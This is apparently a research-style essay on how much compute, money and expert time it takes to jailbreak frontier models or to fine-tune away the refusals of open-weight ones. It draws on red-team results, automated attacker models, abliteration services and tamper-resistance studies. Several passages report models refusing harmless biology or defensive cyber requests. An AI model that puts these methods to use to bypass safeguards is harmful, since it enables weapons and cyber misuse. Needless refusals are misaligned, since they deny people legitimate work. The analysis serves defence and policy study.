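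The same safety-trained model resisted attacks on some subjects much better than on others. The low-compute attack needed about five times as much compute to get help with harassment and bullying as with cybercrime. For chemical and biological weapons, the model gave more harmful answers per unit of compute than before safety training. Ehghaghi and colleagues suspect that uneven training data is the cause, citing research that found more than three times as many examples for some kinds of harm as for others. In this case, the compute an attack needed seems to have depended on how much attention the developer gave each subject rather than on how severe the harm was.

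All of these attacks took little compute in absolute terms. A full run of the most demanding one, covering 200 requests with ten steps each, took three to ten hours on a single graphics chip, or no more than three minutes per request. The models were also much smaller than the leading commercial ones and had no classifiers or account checks around them. The fivefold difference is therefore good evidence that safety training can be uneven, but it can't be used to predict how hard it would be to misuse a well-defended hosted model.

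### Whether the answers are any good

Nikolić and colleagues (2025) call the loss of quality in a jailbroken model's answers the "jailbreak tax". It can make a long project much harder to complete. If a task needs ten correct answers and each has a 90% chance of being right, all ten will be right about 35% of the time. If the jailbreak cuts each answer's chance to 50%, all ten will be right about once in a thousand tries. An expert may notice the mistakes and ask again, but a novice may not find out until the project fails.

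In Anthropic's tests, some attacks more than halved a model's science score, which is evidence for a large jailbreak tax. But the more recent *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu et al., 2026), cited by Timm and colleagues, indicates that the tax disappears as models become more capable. For today's leading models, this finding deserves more weight than results from older or weaker ones. It also means that developers can't rely on jailbreaks to degrade the answers of the models that could do the most damage. A particular jailbreak may still make answers worse, so testers have to check each one.

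FAR.AI's graders checked whether instructions were specific, relevant and usable, but not whether they were scientifically accurate. Some of the 385 expert-guided jailbreaks on Grok 4.5 may therefore produce instructions that sound confident but are wrong. Timm and colleagues argue that the gap between the models is too large for this to change the ranking, which seems right since two models had hundreds of universal jailbreaks and the other two had none.

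Two jailbreaks that each cost $100 to find can differ greatly in what they let an attacker do. In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum proposed a rating system that, like Anthropic's draft severity scale, covers capability gains and scope as well as ease of use (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*).

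## Whether the most dangerous requests cost more to unlock

The rise in jailbreaking time that Davies reported, from 10 minutes to more than seven hours, comes from tests of biological misuse at the UK AI Security Institute. Its experts looked for universal jailbreaks on two leading models released six months apart, between 2024 and 2025. They used a publicly known weakness on the older model, but the newer one required a new, complex attack. The attacks succeeded on 98% of requests to the older model and 89% to the newer one.

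If an expert's time costs $200 an hour (an assumed rate), the older model cost about $33 to break and the newer one about $1,400. The gap is probably wider for novices, because the institute expects a novice to need far longer than seven hours to develop a similar attack on the newer model, whereas a novice might have looked up the older model's public weakness.

The UK government, in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, called this a "roughly 40-fold improvement" between model generations. But the institute identifies the models only as A and B, so outsiders can't tell whether the same company made both. If different companies did, part of the gap may reflect a lasting difference between the companies rather than six months of progress.

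### Biology compared with other subjects

The institute's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* also compares subjects within one model, different providers, and open and closed weights. It reports how long experts took to find a universal jailbreak.

| Comparison | Quicker to break | Slower to break |
|---|---|---|
| Two subjects, same model | Non-biological misuse: 10 minutes | Biological misuse: 5 hours |
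| Two providers, both for biological misuse | 30 minutes | 5 hours |
| Open and closed weights | Open: 20 minutes | Closed: 5 hours |

On the model in the top row, biological requests took 30 times as long to unlock as non-biological ones. This is the most direct evidence that a more dangerous request can take longer to unlock. But it compares only two subjects, one less protected than the other, and the institute doesn't say what the non-biological requests were. They may have been much less dangerous than a biological weapon, or nearly as dangerous but neglected by the developer. The result therefore doesn't show that the time needed for an attack rises steadily with the potential harm.

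Protection also varied within subjects. Some models answered certain malicious requests without a jailbreak. An attacker who needs only those answers can get them just by asking, even if a universal jailbreak for the subject would take a long time to find.

### How much luck could explain

Davies, whose team ran the tests, calls the time taken a "pretty rough metric". Each figure describes one team's search on one model, and luck matters a great deal in a single search. Suppose two models are equally hard to break, and that a search is as likely to succeed in one minute as in any other. The chance that one model takes at least k times as long as the other is then

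2 / (k + 1).

That is 18% for a tenfold gap, 6% for a 30-fold gap and 5% for a 40-fold gap. Luck could easily explain the difference between the two providers, but it is less likely to explain the difference between subjects or between models A and B.

The institute has tested more than 30 systems and may have picked pairs that illustrate its points well, which would make large gaps less surprising. But it reports from its wider testing that jailbreaks are often much easier to find outside biology, so the direction of the difference is more trustworthy than its size.

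The testers have also improved with practice. Davies says his team has developed more sophisticated attacks each time defenders have made progress. If the testers who needed seven hours for the newer model were more skilled than those who needed 10 minutes for the older one, the figures understate how much the safeguards improved.

### Whether smarter models protect themselves

When Davies entered the field, some people expected models to become hard to jailbreak simply by getting smarter.

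The institute checked this with attacks from a public competition, run with Gray Swan, in which people tried to make AI agents misbehave. It compared each model's resistance to the attacks with its score on GPQA, a test of hard science questions. The R² was 0.097, so differences in capability accounted for just under 10% of the variation in resistance. More capable models did slightly better on average, but Davies contrasts this with the 40-fold difference between models A and B, which he attributes to targeted investment in safeguards.

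A low R² doesn't prove that capability has no effect. If some developers worked much harder on safeguards than others, the results could be scattered enough to obscure a real benefit from capability. But the leading companies' larger defence budgets should have made capable models look more resistant than capability alone would, yet the relation was still weak. A science test may also be a poor measure of the ability to recognise malicious requests.

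Greater capability can even make a system easier to attack. If the main model improves but the classifier around it doesn't, the model may be able to interpret messages that the classifier can't.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied the model, provides a more controlled comparison. OpenAI ran the same jailbreak prompts on five of its models without the classifiers that normally surround them. The table shows the share of attacks each model refused.

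| Subject | GPT-5.5 Thinking | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 11.5% | 5.8% | 73.8% | 85.8% | 97.3% |
| Biology, severe | 12.1% | 10.3% | 73.0% | 81.3% | 98.2% |
| Violence, moderate | 22.3% | 21.6% | 77.0% | 89.5% | 94.7% |
| Violence, severe | 38.0% | 48.3% | 89.3% | 90.5% | 98.3% |
| Cyber | 57.0% | 59.0% | 87.5% | 79.8% | 91.5% |

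GPT-5.6 Sol was more capable than GPT-5.5, but it resisted the attacks only slightly better in cyber and worse in high-risk biology. The large improvement came with the GPT-6 models, and OpenAI credits new training methods for it. The table exaggerates the improvement, because OpenAI had attacker models write the prompts to break earlier GPT models. But half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training, so Astra's high scores aren't just from memorising familiar attacks.

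Capability may still have helped. OpenAI says the three GPT-6 models had the same types of data and training. Luna is the fastest and cheapest, and Astra is the most capable. In four of the five categories, more capable models refused more attacks. The exception was cyber, where Luna did better than Sol, perhaps because Luna refuses more requests overall, including legitimate ones. OpenAI also had more reason to work on Astra's safeguards, so the models may not have received equal effort. Still, the results suggest that a smarter model may learn more from the same safety training, even if intelligence does little to protect a model without it.

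We can also use the table to check roughly whether models guard more dangerous requests better within a subject. All five models refused more attacks involving severe violence than moderate violence. In biology, refusals did not differ consistently between the high-risk and severe categories. A plan to kill someone may be easier to recognise as malicious than a milder request, whereas a severe biology request can look like ordinary virology. But the prompts differed between categories, so some sets of attacks may have been better than others.

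### Six hours to break GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards

Cybersecurity is a useful test of why biology has had stronger protection, because both the possible harm and the legitimate demand are great. OpenAI's worst-case scenarios include a self-spreading attack on widely used software, the disruption of critical infrastructure and a multibillion-dollar intrusion into the banking system. Security staff need much of the same help as attackers, since they have to find a flaw before they can fix it.

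In its system card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI reports that the UK institute found a universal jailbreak for cyber requests after six hours of expert work. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied, including tasks in which the model acted over many steps. OpenAI then changed the safeguards, but a configuration problem kept the institute from checking whether the final version was effective.

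Six hours is close to the time the institute needed for biological requests on the best-defended model in its 2025 report, and 36 times the 10 minutes it needed for non-biological requests on another model. Those non-biological requests may not have been about cyber, so the comparison doesn't establish progress on a single subject. The six-hour result does show that strong protection needn't be limited to biology.

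OpenAI put much more effort into GPT-5.6, which came out in July 2026. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the cyber safeguards on Sol, the largest model in the family, blocked about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those on earlier models. OpenAI also used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100, a type of AI chip, to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. At an assumed $1 an hour, that is more than $700,000 of computing.

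The best universal jailbreak from this search hardly affected the model's abilities. With blocking turned off, the model solved 83.0% of a set of cyber tasks under the jailbreak and 83.6% without it. With the safeguards on, the jailbreak initially worked on 10% of the tasks, and after OpenAI's fixes it worked on none.

Even so, the institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of its tests, often within hours. Some let the model complete long tasks, such as finding software flaws and developing exploits for them, apparently with no loss of ability. OpenAI worked to fix the jailbreaks the institute reported, but the institute expects further testing to find similar ones.

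The long tasks matter because OpenAI relies partly on attackers having to get past its safeguards many times. It expects serious cyber misuse to require dozens or hundreds of exchanges with the model. In OpenAI's tests, its monitors caught 80.6% of high-risk cyber cases. If they caught each exchange independently at that rate, only about one attacker in 3,600 would get five in a row past them. A universal jailbreak removes this advantage, because a method that gets past the monitors once can work again on later exchanges.

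The institute's testers could see the exact wording of OpenAI's rules, the monitor's reasoning and the classifiers' decisions as they happened. An outsider would lack this help and would probably need longer, though nobody knows how much longer. FAR.AI's testers, who also lacked it, tried 1,500 ready-made attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol and found no universal jailbreak in any subject. The model's safeguards therefore seem strong against low-effort, general-purpose attacks but still breakable by skilled people who know how they work.

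OpenAI released Astra in September and rated it "Critical" for cyber, a rating no earlier OpenAI model had received (*Path to Astra*, 2026). For biology, OpenAI was still preparing for a future model to reach that level. Four private companies tested Astra with some inside information and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. OpenAI's own searches found jailbreaks that produced help with developing exploits, and it put fixes in place. These results are encouraging, but they don't include a number of hours to compare with the institute's six hours for GPT-5.5.

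### Investment or fewer legitimate uses

The UK institute gives two explanations for biology's stronger protection. Developers have invested more in it, partly by building classifiers specifically for biological misuse. Biology also has fewer legitimate uses that resemble the dangerous ones, so a strict filter blocks fewer requests from ordinary customers.

Investment better explains the differences over time and between companies. Biology's legitimate uses didn't change enough in the six months between models A and B to explain the rise from 10 minutes to seven hours. They also can't explain the gap between 30 minutes and five hours at two providers, because they are the same whichever company's model a scientist chooses.

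Legitimate use helps to explain why the same investment may buy less protection in cyber. Suppose that a filter strict enough to stop most attackers also blocks 5% of borderline but legitimate requests. If biologists make 1,000 such requests a day, the filter wrongly blocks 50. If programmers make 100,000, it blocks 5,000, and the developer has a much stronger reason to loosen it. (These numbers are invented.)

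OpenAI's policy for GPT-5.6 follows this reasoning. The company argued that broad access would help defenders more than attackers, because the model was better at finding and fixing flaws than at attacking well-defended targets. It therefore allowed many tasks that could serve either purpose. When a developer deliberately permits a request, attackers have no safeguard to bypass, but permitting it can be reasonable if defenders gain enough.

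The monitors on GPT-5.6 also missed a larger share of the high-risk test cases in cyber (19.4%) than in biology (5.2%). This fits both explanations, because the line between attack and defence may be harder to draw in cyber, or OpenAI may have had more time to improve its biology monitors. The two sets of test cases may also have differed in difficulty.

The same conflict appears in biology. In OpenAI's tests of the models without their outside filters, GPT-5.4 refused about 30% of harmless requests about advanced biology, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused about 1%. Over the same period, the share of severe biology requests that the models handled safely fell from 96.1% to 94.3%. Astra raised that share to 99.8% while refusing 2.2% of the harmless requests, so better training can improve safety without refusing as many harmless requests as GPT-5.4 did.

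SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that with the outside filters on, Astra refused 82.9% of the requests it should have refused, compared with 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra also blocked 4.7% of harmless requests, compared with 1% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Legitimate users can lose much more in cybersecurity. In one of OpenAI's tests, Astra had to write proof-of-concept exploits, which defenders use to confirm that a flaw is real. It completed 2.4% of these tasks with its standard safeguards and 92% in a version for approved defenders. OpenAI admitted before the launch that the standard safeguards would cause more friction than it ultimately wanted. It was willing to block a lot of useful work once it judged the model dangerous enough.

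The evidence therefore favours the view that attack cost rises with harm where developers invest in raising it, counting both the money they spend and the usefulness their models lose. How much each kind of investment matters is still uncertain. To separate their effects, one team would have to attack the biology and cyber safeguards on the same model, with the same access, after the developer had put similar work into both.

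## Why later attacks cost less: reuse, switching models and automation

The hours and dollars that testers report are mostly the price of finding a working jailbreak for the first time. Anyone who uses it afterwards pays much less. If a universal jailbreak costs $10,000 to find and people use it 1,000 times before the developer repairs the weakness, each use costs $10. (These figures are invented.)

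A cyber jailbreak that a thief pays for to break into online shops will probably also work for someone who wants to shut down a hospital's computers. The second attack could do far more harm, but getting past the safeguard costs no more.

### Sharing and repair

Sharing a jailbreak spreads its cost over more uses, and repairing the weakness stops them. Let F be the cost of finding the jailbreak, n the average number of uses before the developer notices it, s the number of uses per day by everyone who has it, and d the number of days the developer then needs for the repair. Then

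cost per use = F / (n + s × d).

If F is $10,000, n is 1,000 and each user makes 20 requests a day, the cost per use is:

| Number of users | Repair takes a week | Repair takes a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $8.77 | $9.80 |
| 100 | $0.67 | $3.33 |

In this example, sharing the jailbreak lowers the cost per use only after the developer notices it. Before then, if each use is equally likely to give the jailbreak away, a hundred users get through the same 1,000 uses in half a day that would take one user 50 days. The finder therefore has a reason to keep the jailbreak to himself. But while the developer works on a repair, a hundred users can make a hundred times as many requests as one, so fast repair matters most for a jailbreak that many people already have.

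Attackers may also pay very different amounts from the average. One person may spend the whole $10,000 because he expects to earn more than that, and then sell or publish the jailbreak. A later user with $50 and much worse intentions can use it, though he could never have afforded to find it himself. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, some of the jailbreaks that worked in FAR.AI's tests used building blocks that anyone could find in about fifteen minutes with a search engine.

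*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), proposes that the US government include "diffusion" when it judges how serious a jailbreak is. Diffusion ranges from a jailbreak that only one sophisticated team can reproduce to one whose exact prompt has been published. It is sensible to grade diffusion separately, because a jailbreak can move from one end of this range to the other in an afternoon without any change in the safeguard.

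Stopping attackers from reusing a jailbreak can harm legitimate users. In June 2026, US officials heard that researchers at Amazon and several other companies had jailbroken Claude Fable 5. When Anthropic didn't immediately fix the problem and disable access, the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using the model, and Anthropic withdrew it from the public. Anthropic described the weakness as potentially narrow and not universal, while the government stressed that a trusted partner had reported it. If Anthropic was right, every customer lost access to the model because of a jailbreak that few attackers could have reused for much.

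The developer of an open-weight model can't patch copies that people have already downloaded, so an attack that works on them can be reused without limit, and its cost per use keeps falling towards zero.

### The weakest model that is good enough

An attacker who can't afford to break one model can try another. FAR.AI describes this as a race in which the attacker may give up, attract the attention of security staff or find a model he can break. The cost of attacking is therefore the cost of jailbreaking whichever model is cheapest to break among those able to do the task. Two of the four models FAR.AI tested were cheap to jailbreak, so for any task that all four could do, the strong safeguards on the other two didn't raise the cost.

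Because attackers can switch models, the link between a model's ability and the cost of attacking its safeguards is temporary. When only one model can do something, the cost of getting its help depends on its safeguards. Each later release can add a less costly way to get the same help.

In October 2026, the best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, had a cybersecurity score of 160 from the research group Epoch AI (Mantell and Stewart 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). GPT-5.4 had reached 157 in March, and GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview had reached 162 and 165 in April. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra led with 171. A criminal could therefore download a model for a plan that needed a score of 160, but would have had to get past Anthropic's or OpenAI's safeguards for a plan that needed 171. Some of the scores come from only a few tests, so the exact level at which a criminal would have had to get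 past those safeguards is uncertain.

Attackers who switch to an open model may meet hardly any safeguards. When the nonprofit SaferAI tested GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, the model refused none of the offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that safeguards had barely impeded its tests of two open models.

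The open models were also cheaper to run. One long attempt at breaking into a simulated company network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The DeepSeek model did not get as far into the network, but an attacker could run it about 70 times for the cost of one attempt with Opus.

### How far behind the open models are

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag between open and closed models by taking an open model's score on a general index of ability and finding the first publicly available closed model to match it. On 3 December 2026, the best open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from China, and a closed model had reached its score 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

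Anyone could already download Kimi for the last 29 of the 93 days. Its weights came out on 4 November, 64 days after the release of the closed model with the same score. Those 64 days are the better measure of how long the ability was available only from closed models. Developers of closed models may have had longer to prepare, because they often have a model in private before they release it.

The lag is longer in cybersecurity. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) estimates it at six to seven months, based on GLM-5.3. AISI had found a lag of four to seven months for GLM-5.2, down from six to ten months for the open models of early and mid-2025. Lee and Barry's longer estimate, from October, doesn't necessarily mean that open developers had slowed down, since the two groups used different tests. Closed models had also made two of the largest jumps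 in cyber ability that AISI had ever measured, with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April.

*How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, put open models' lag at four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers may have tuned their models to the public tests, so the longer lag could be closer to what an attacker would find in practice.

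A few months can also make a large difference in ability when models are improving quickly. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the best cyber skills of any open model at its release, but was significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

### The adaptation buffer

If a dangerous ability will be available without safeguards in a few months, protecting it on the leading models can only delay attackers. The policy researcher Helen Toner argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that this delay is valuable if defenders use it to prepare. She calls it an "adaptation buffer", a limited period in which defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do.

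Toner's argument starts from the fact that the cost of matching a fixed level of AI performance drops quickly, even though each new leading model costs more to train than the last. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics chip match the performance of leading models within about a year. Helping a novice attack a power grid takes a fixed level of performance, so restricting that ability would mean controlling more and more people and increasingly ordinary computers. She thinks this would be both ineffective and a threat to freedom.

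During the buffer, governments and companies can reduce the harm the ability will do once it spreads. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) recommends this as a complement to controlling which systems developers build and who gets them. Toner's examples include helping critical infrastructure operators improve their security, screening orders for synthetic DNA, and stockpiling protective equipment.

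Open developers can lengthen the buffer by delaying a release. Abdullahi reports in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* that Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 while it completed safety work. Better forecasting also helps, because in Toner's account the buffer begins when people can clearly foresee the ability, which may be well before any company releases a model that has it.

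The buffer can also be shorter than the open-weight lag, because a closed model with poor safeguards or a cheap jailbreak of the leading model ends it just as an open model does. The lag is therefore the most time that safeguards on released models can provide, and any further time has to come from the forecast.

The value of this time depends on how fast defenders can work. At an illustrative rate of 5% of vulnerable systems a month, they would secure 15% in three months and 30% in six. A software company can write and distribute many updates in three months, but that is hardly enough time to design and approve a vaccine or to replace old control systems in thousands of water plants.

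Finding a software flaw early is of limited use to defenders if the published fix reveals it to attackers weeks before users get the update. Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, gave the model GLM-5.3 security fixes for the Firefox browser that were already public but had not yet reached users. The model turned the fixes for six releases into working exploits, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each.

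The arrival of GLM-5.3 was an early test of how useful the buffer had been. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, revisits a claim he had made a few weeks earlier. He had argued that GLM-5.3 was as dangerous as Mythos Preview and that little had visibly changed more than a month after its release. He concluded that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had leaked in April.

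A wave of disclosures of critical software flaws followed, which security workers called "Black October". By the end of the month, Lambert still largely held his view but was nervous about it, and thought "fine" might understate how expensive and turbulent the coming period would be. His comparison may also overrate GLM-5.3, which scored five points below Mythos Preview on Epoch's cyber index.

The lack of a catastrophe doesn't show how useful the buffer was. These models may have been less dangerous than people feared, or defenders may have fixed enough of the worst flaws between April and September. Lambert points out that an attack needs much more than an exploit. In the Firefox case, the attacker must also get people to visit a malicious website. A six-month buffer seems worthwhile for cybersecurity. In biology, useful preparations take years, so the buffer's value depends much more on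 starting them before the ability arrives.

### AI models that attack other models

An attacker can also save effort by having an AI model search for attacks. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, studied how well this works for attackers and targets of different ability. They removed the refusals of 22 open models so that the models would cooperate as attackers, and tested more than 600 pairings of attacker and target. The 29 targets ranged from very small open models to leading closed models of the time. Each attacker had up to 25 tries at each of 50 harmful requests.

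Better models were better attackers, and a target became much harder to break once it was more capable than the attacker. The researchers measured ability by the share of correct answers on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. To compare two scores, they converted each into log-odds, L(x) = ln(x / (1 − x)), and subtracted:

gap = L(attacker's score) − L(target's score).

For the typical target, the success rate then followed

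L(success rate) = 1.73 × gap − 0.79.

| Attacker's score | Target's score | Predicted success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 60% | 71% |
| 60% | 60% | 31% |
| 80% | 80% | 31% |
| 60% | 80% | 8% |

Panfilov and colleagues predict that human attackers will become less effective as models overtake them, because a person's ability stays about the same. But a person can use the latest open model to carry out the attack. If open models keep improving as fast as closed ones, the gap between them stays constant, and so does the success rate against each new target. A model already in use, however, becomes easier to attack as open models improve. In the table, the chance of a successful attack on a target that scores 80% rises from 8% to 31% when the best available attacker's score rises from 60% to 80%, although nobody has weakened the target's safeguards.

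This relation between ability and resistance is much stronger than the one the UK AI Security Institute found between models' science scores and their resistance to human attacks. The range of targets may explain much of the difference. Ability matters a great deal when the comparison includes very small models, but among leading models it may matter less than how much each developer has spent on safeguards. Panfilov and colleagues also found four early Llama models that resisted attackers far more capable than themselves, which they attribute to intensive safety training. They had to leave these models out of the main trend, so the formula may not reliably predict how a heavily defended system will perform.

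An attacking model's success correlated more strongly with its scores in subjects such as psychology than with those in science and engineering. The researchers suspect that attacking other models partly requires persuasion. If so, a developer that tests a new model only for its knowledge of weapons or hacking may miss how much it could help someone attack other models. A weaker model trained specifically to attack could also do better than its general ability suggests, though such models have so far tended to do poorly against newer targets.

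In February 2026, AISI automated the search for universal jailbreaks and reported a cost of about $330 against one of the best-defended systems.

CNAS sees that result as the start of a period in which attacks are easier to find. In January, Anthropic had reported finding no universal jailbreak of its newest classifiers in more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming. When AISI tested Fable 5 before its June release, it found a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and one for longer tasks within days. The two groups of testers had different skills and access, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the change came from automation.

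Software security gives a rough idea of how fast the cost of an automated search can fall. Xint's *The falling cost of a hack* tracked the cost of using publicly available models to find one serious flaw in a browser component. In May 2026 no model could find it, in July one found it for $43, and in September one found it for $4. This is an analogy for jailbreaks rather than a forecast, because a jailbreak is a different kind of weakness and Xint, which sells automated security testing, chose the flaw itself.

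### Defenders have the same tools

Developers can also automate the search for flaws, as OpenAI did on a large scale before releasing GPT-5.6. In the race between attacker and defender that Majumdar and Chavan describe, a tool that makes both sides ten times faster at finding flaws leaves the attacker's chance of winning unchanged. Automation therefore lowers the real cost of an attack only if it helps attackers more than defenders.

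Automation might well help attackers more than defenders. Panfilov and colleagues cite Howe and colleagues (2025), who compared the computing power spent on attacks with that spent on training models to resist them and concluded that attackers gained more. Automation also gives novice attackers some of the skill that a developer's red team already has.

But the developer has advantages that the comparison leaves out. It can search for attacks before the release, with full knowledge of its own safeguards, and one fix to a hosted model protects every user. An attacker who automates his search has to send many requests to the developer's computers, and each is a chance for account monitoring to catch him.

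These advantages depend on the developer continuing to search after release. Panfilov and colleagues advise companies to retest the models they already offer whenever a substantially stronger open model comes out. Such models came out every few months in the second half of 2026, so a jailbreak price measured in the summer could be out of date by autumn.

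## The cost of removing safeguards by fine-tuning

Someone who has fine-tuned a private copy of an open-weight model until it stops refusing doesn't need a jailbreak and can simply ask.

### Why refusals are easy to train away

In 2024, Arditi and colleagues found that they could reliably disable a model's refusals by removing just one pattern, the "refusal direction", from its weights. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) proposes copying this pattern from the original model into a fine-tuned version that has started refusing less, to restore refusals without further training.

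Such a repair is useful because refusals can also weaken by accident. If a company fine-tunes a model on its own harmless documents, the model may start answering dangerous requests.

Fine-tuning takes roughly this much computation:

operations = 6 × parameters × tokens of training text.

Fine-tuning a model with 70 billion parameters on a million tokens takes about 4 × 10¹⁷ operations, or about 18 minutes on one leading AI chip. At an assumed $4.50 an hour, that would cost a little over $1. Meta pretrained Llama 2 on about two trillion tokens, two million times as many. Real attacks cost far more than $1, because the attacker also has to set up the hardware, prepare the examples and pay for failed attempts.

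The formula has no term for the subjects a model can answer questions about, so removing refusals takes no more computation for a model that can explain pathogens than for an equally large one that can't. The attacker may also unlock many subjects at once. On one hosted model, the UK AI Security Institute's experts needed 30 times as long to unlock biological misuse as other misuse. If much the same pattern underlies refusals on every subject, fine-tuning removes that difference along with the refusals.

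### What it has cost since 2023

In 2023, Qi and colleagues removed a commercial model's safety behaviour by fine-tuning it on ten examples through its developer's fine-tuning service, for at most a few dollars. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) reviews this and other early results, including BadLlama, in which Gade and colleagues undid the safety training of a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. Lermen and colleagues did the same to the 70-billion-parameter version.

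| Model | Year of test | Reported cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-Chat, 13 billion parameters | 2023 | Under $200 | Safety training undone |
| Llama 2-Chat, 70 billion parameters | 2023 | Under $200 | Refusals cut to about 1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2026 | Under $500, plus about ten hours' work | Refusals cut from 100% to 5% |
| GLM-5.3 | 2026 | About $1,200 | Safeguards removed |

The Kimi figures come from *Automated draft from LLL*, a summary of a safety evaluation by several universities and research groups. The GLM figure comes from Vonk's *Open weights, no brakes* (2026). Much of the rise in cost is probably due to model size, since Kimi K2.5 has about a trillion parameters.

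The danger rose far more than the cost. Llama 2 was of little use to a hacker. According to Vonk's account of tests by Anthropic, GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit for a known flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine in 50 of 410 attempts. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release, succeeded in 56. GLM-5.3 also found several previously unknown flaws in a popular browser in a day, with less than an hour of a researcher's attention.

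Labor may cost more than computing. At an assumed $200 an hour, the ten hours of work on Kimi K2.5 would cost $2,000, four times the limit given for computing. *What is model distillation and why does it matter for AI safety?* concludes that anyone with basic expertise and a few hundred dollars could remove such a model's safety training. This conclusion may be too strong, because a red-teamer did the work on Kimi K2.5, and a beginner could waste much of the money or damage the model.

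Tampering that stops a model from refusing can also make it much less useful. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, tested 21 open models with up to 8 billion parameters against nine kinds of tampering. When they pushed one model, Qwen3-8B, to comply as fully as possible, its score on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning fell from 59% to 18%.

The researchers therefore counted only attacks that lowered a model's score by no more than a tenth, and tried 40 variations of each attack on each model. All 21 models had at least one serious weakness. The worst result for each was above 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1 for how fully and convincingly a model complies with harmful requests. Smaller experiments on models with 32 billion and 70 billion parameters gave scores of 0.86 to 0.93, so larger models were not obviously better protected, except that attacking them takes more computing.

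The developer's ordinary safety work made little difference either. Among models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and no special defence against tampering, including Llama models with substantial safety training, the worst scores all fell between 0.86 and 0.90. On hosted models, by contrast, investment seems to be the main reason some safeguards take much longer to break.

OpenAI reached a similar result with its own open model, gpt-oss. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes training the model to comply with unsafe prompts. Refusals fell to nearly 0%, and the model kept its scores on tests such as graduate-level science questions.

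### Models without refusals, from $20 a month

People can also rent a model with its refusals removed instead of making or downloading one. Abliteration.ai has offered such models from $20 a month since September 2026, according to *AI Safety Removal Service Sells for $20 a Month* (Mills, 2026). The company is named after "abliteration", a way of removing refusals by editing a model's weights directly.

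One of its models is a version of GLM-5.3 with the safeguards removed. Going by Vonk's figure, users would pay $1,200 to remove the safeguards themselves, as much as five years' subscription, and would also have to pay for the hardware to run the model.

The subscription costs about as much as access to a jailbroken hosted model, but it's harder to cut off because Z.ai can't withdraw GLM-5.3 from a company that already has the weights.

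Abliteration.ai sells openly to businesses. Its website, *Unrestricted AI API + Enterprise Policy Gateway*, lists red teams, researchers and defence contractors among its intended customers. Some of them have a real need for such a model, because mainstream models may refuse a tester's request to imitate an attack. The company says its GLM model keeps the original's reasoning and programming abilities. However, according to 商傳媒's *AI安全擔憂之際 Abliteration反其道推「不說不」模型* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, the model won't write material about child sexual abuse or self-harm.

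Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted in the same report, was alarmed that an American company was selling dangerous capabilities with no oversight. No US federal policy requires developers to build safeguards into their models, and the government's voluntary safety checks don't cover open models.

The operator of a rented model keeps some control over its use. Abliteration.ai offers businesses audit logs and rules for blocking requests, and it could refuse a suspicious customer. But it keeps no customer data by default, which makes misuse harder to investigate. Customers can also use other providers. AllModels' *Abliterated Model Router* offers versions of GLM-5.3 and a DeepSeek model with their safeguards removed, hosted by several competing providers, and switches providers automatically if one is unavailable.

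In May 2026, the Financial Times and the AI safety group Alice used free tools to remove the safeguards from Google's Gemma 3 and Meta's Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes, Mills reports. The altered models then answered questions about chlorine gas and ricin. Getting these answers took little work, but the test doesn't show whether they would have helped anyone carry out an attack.

### Training a model to resist tampering

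Developers can't stop people from retraining an open model, so researchers have looked for ways to make the retraining fail. Some simulate an attack during training and adjust the model so that the attack achieves less.

The designers of these defences often report that they withstand fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples. But according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, the best defences last only several hundred training steps (single adjustments of the weights) when outsiders attack them. Even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. A defence that made an attack take 100 times longer might raise the computing cost from 50 cents to $50, which would deter few attackers.

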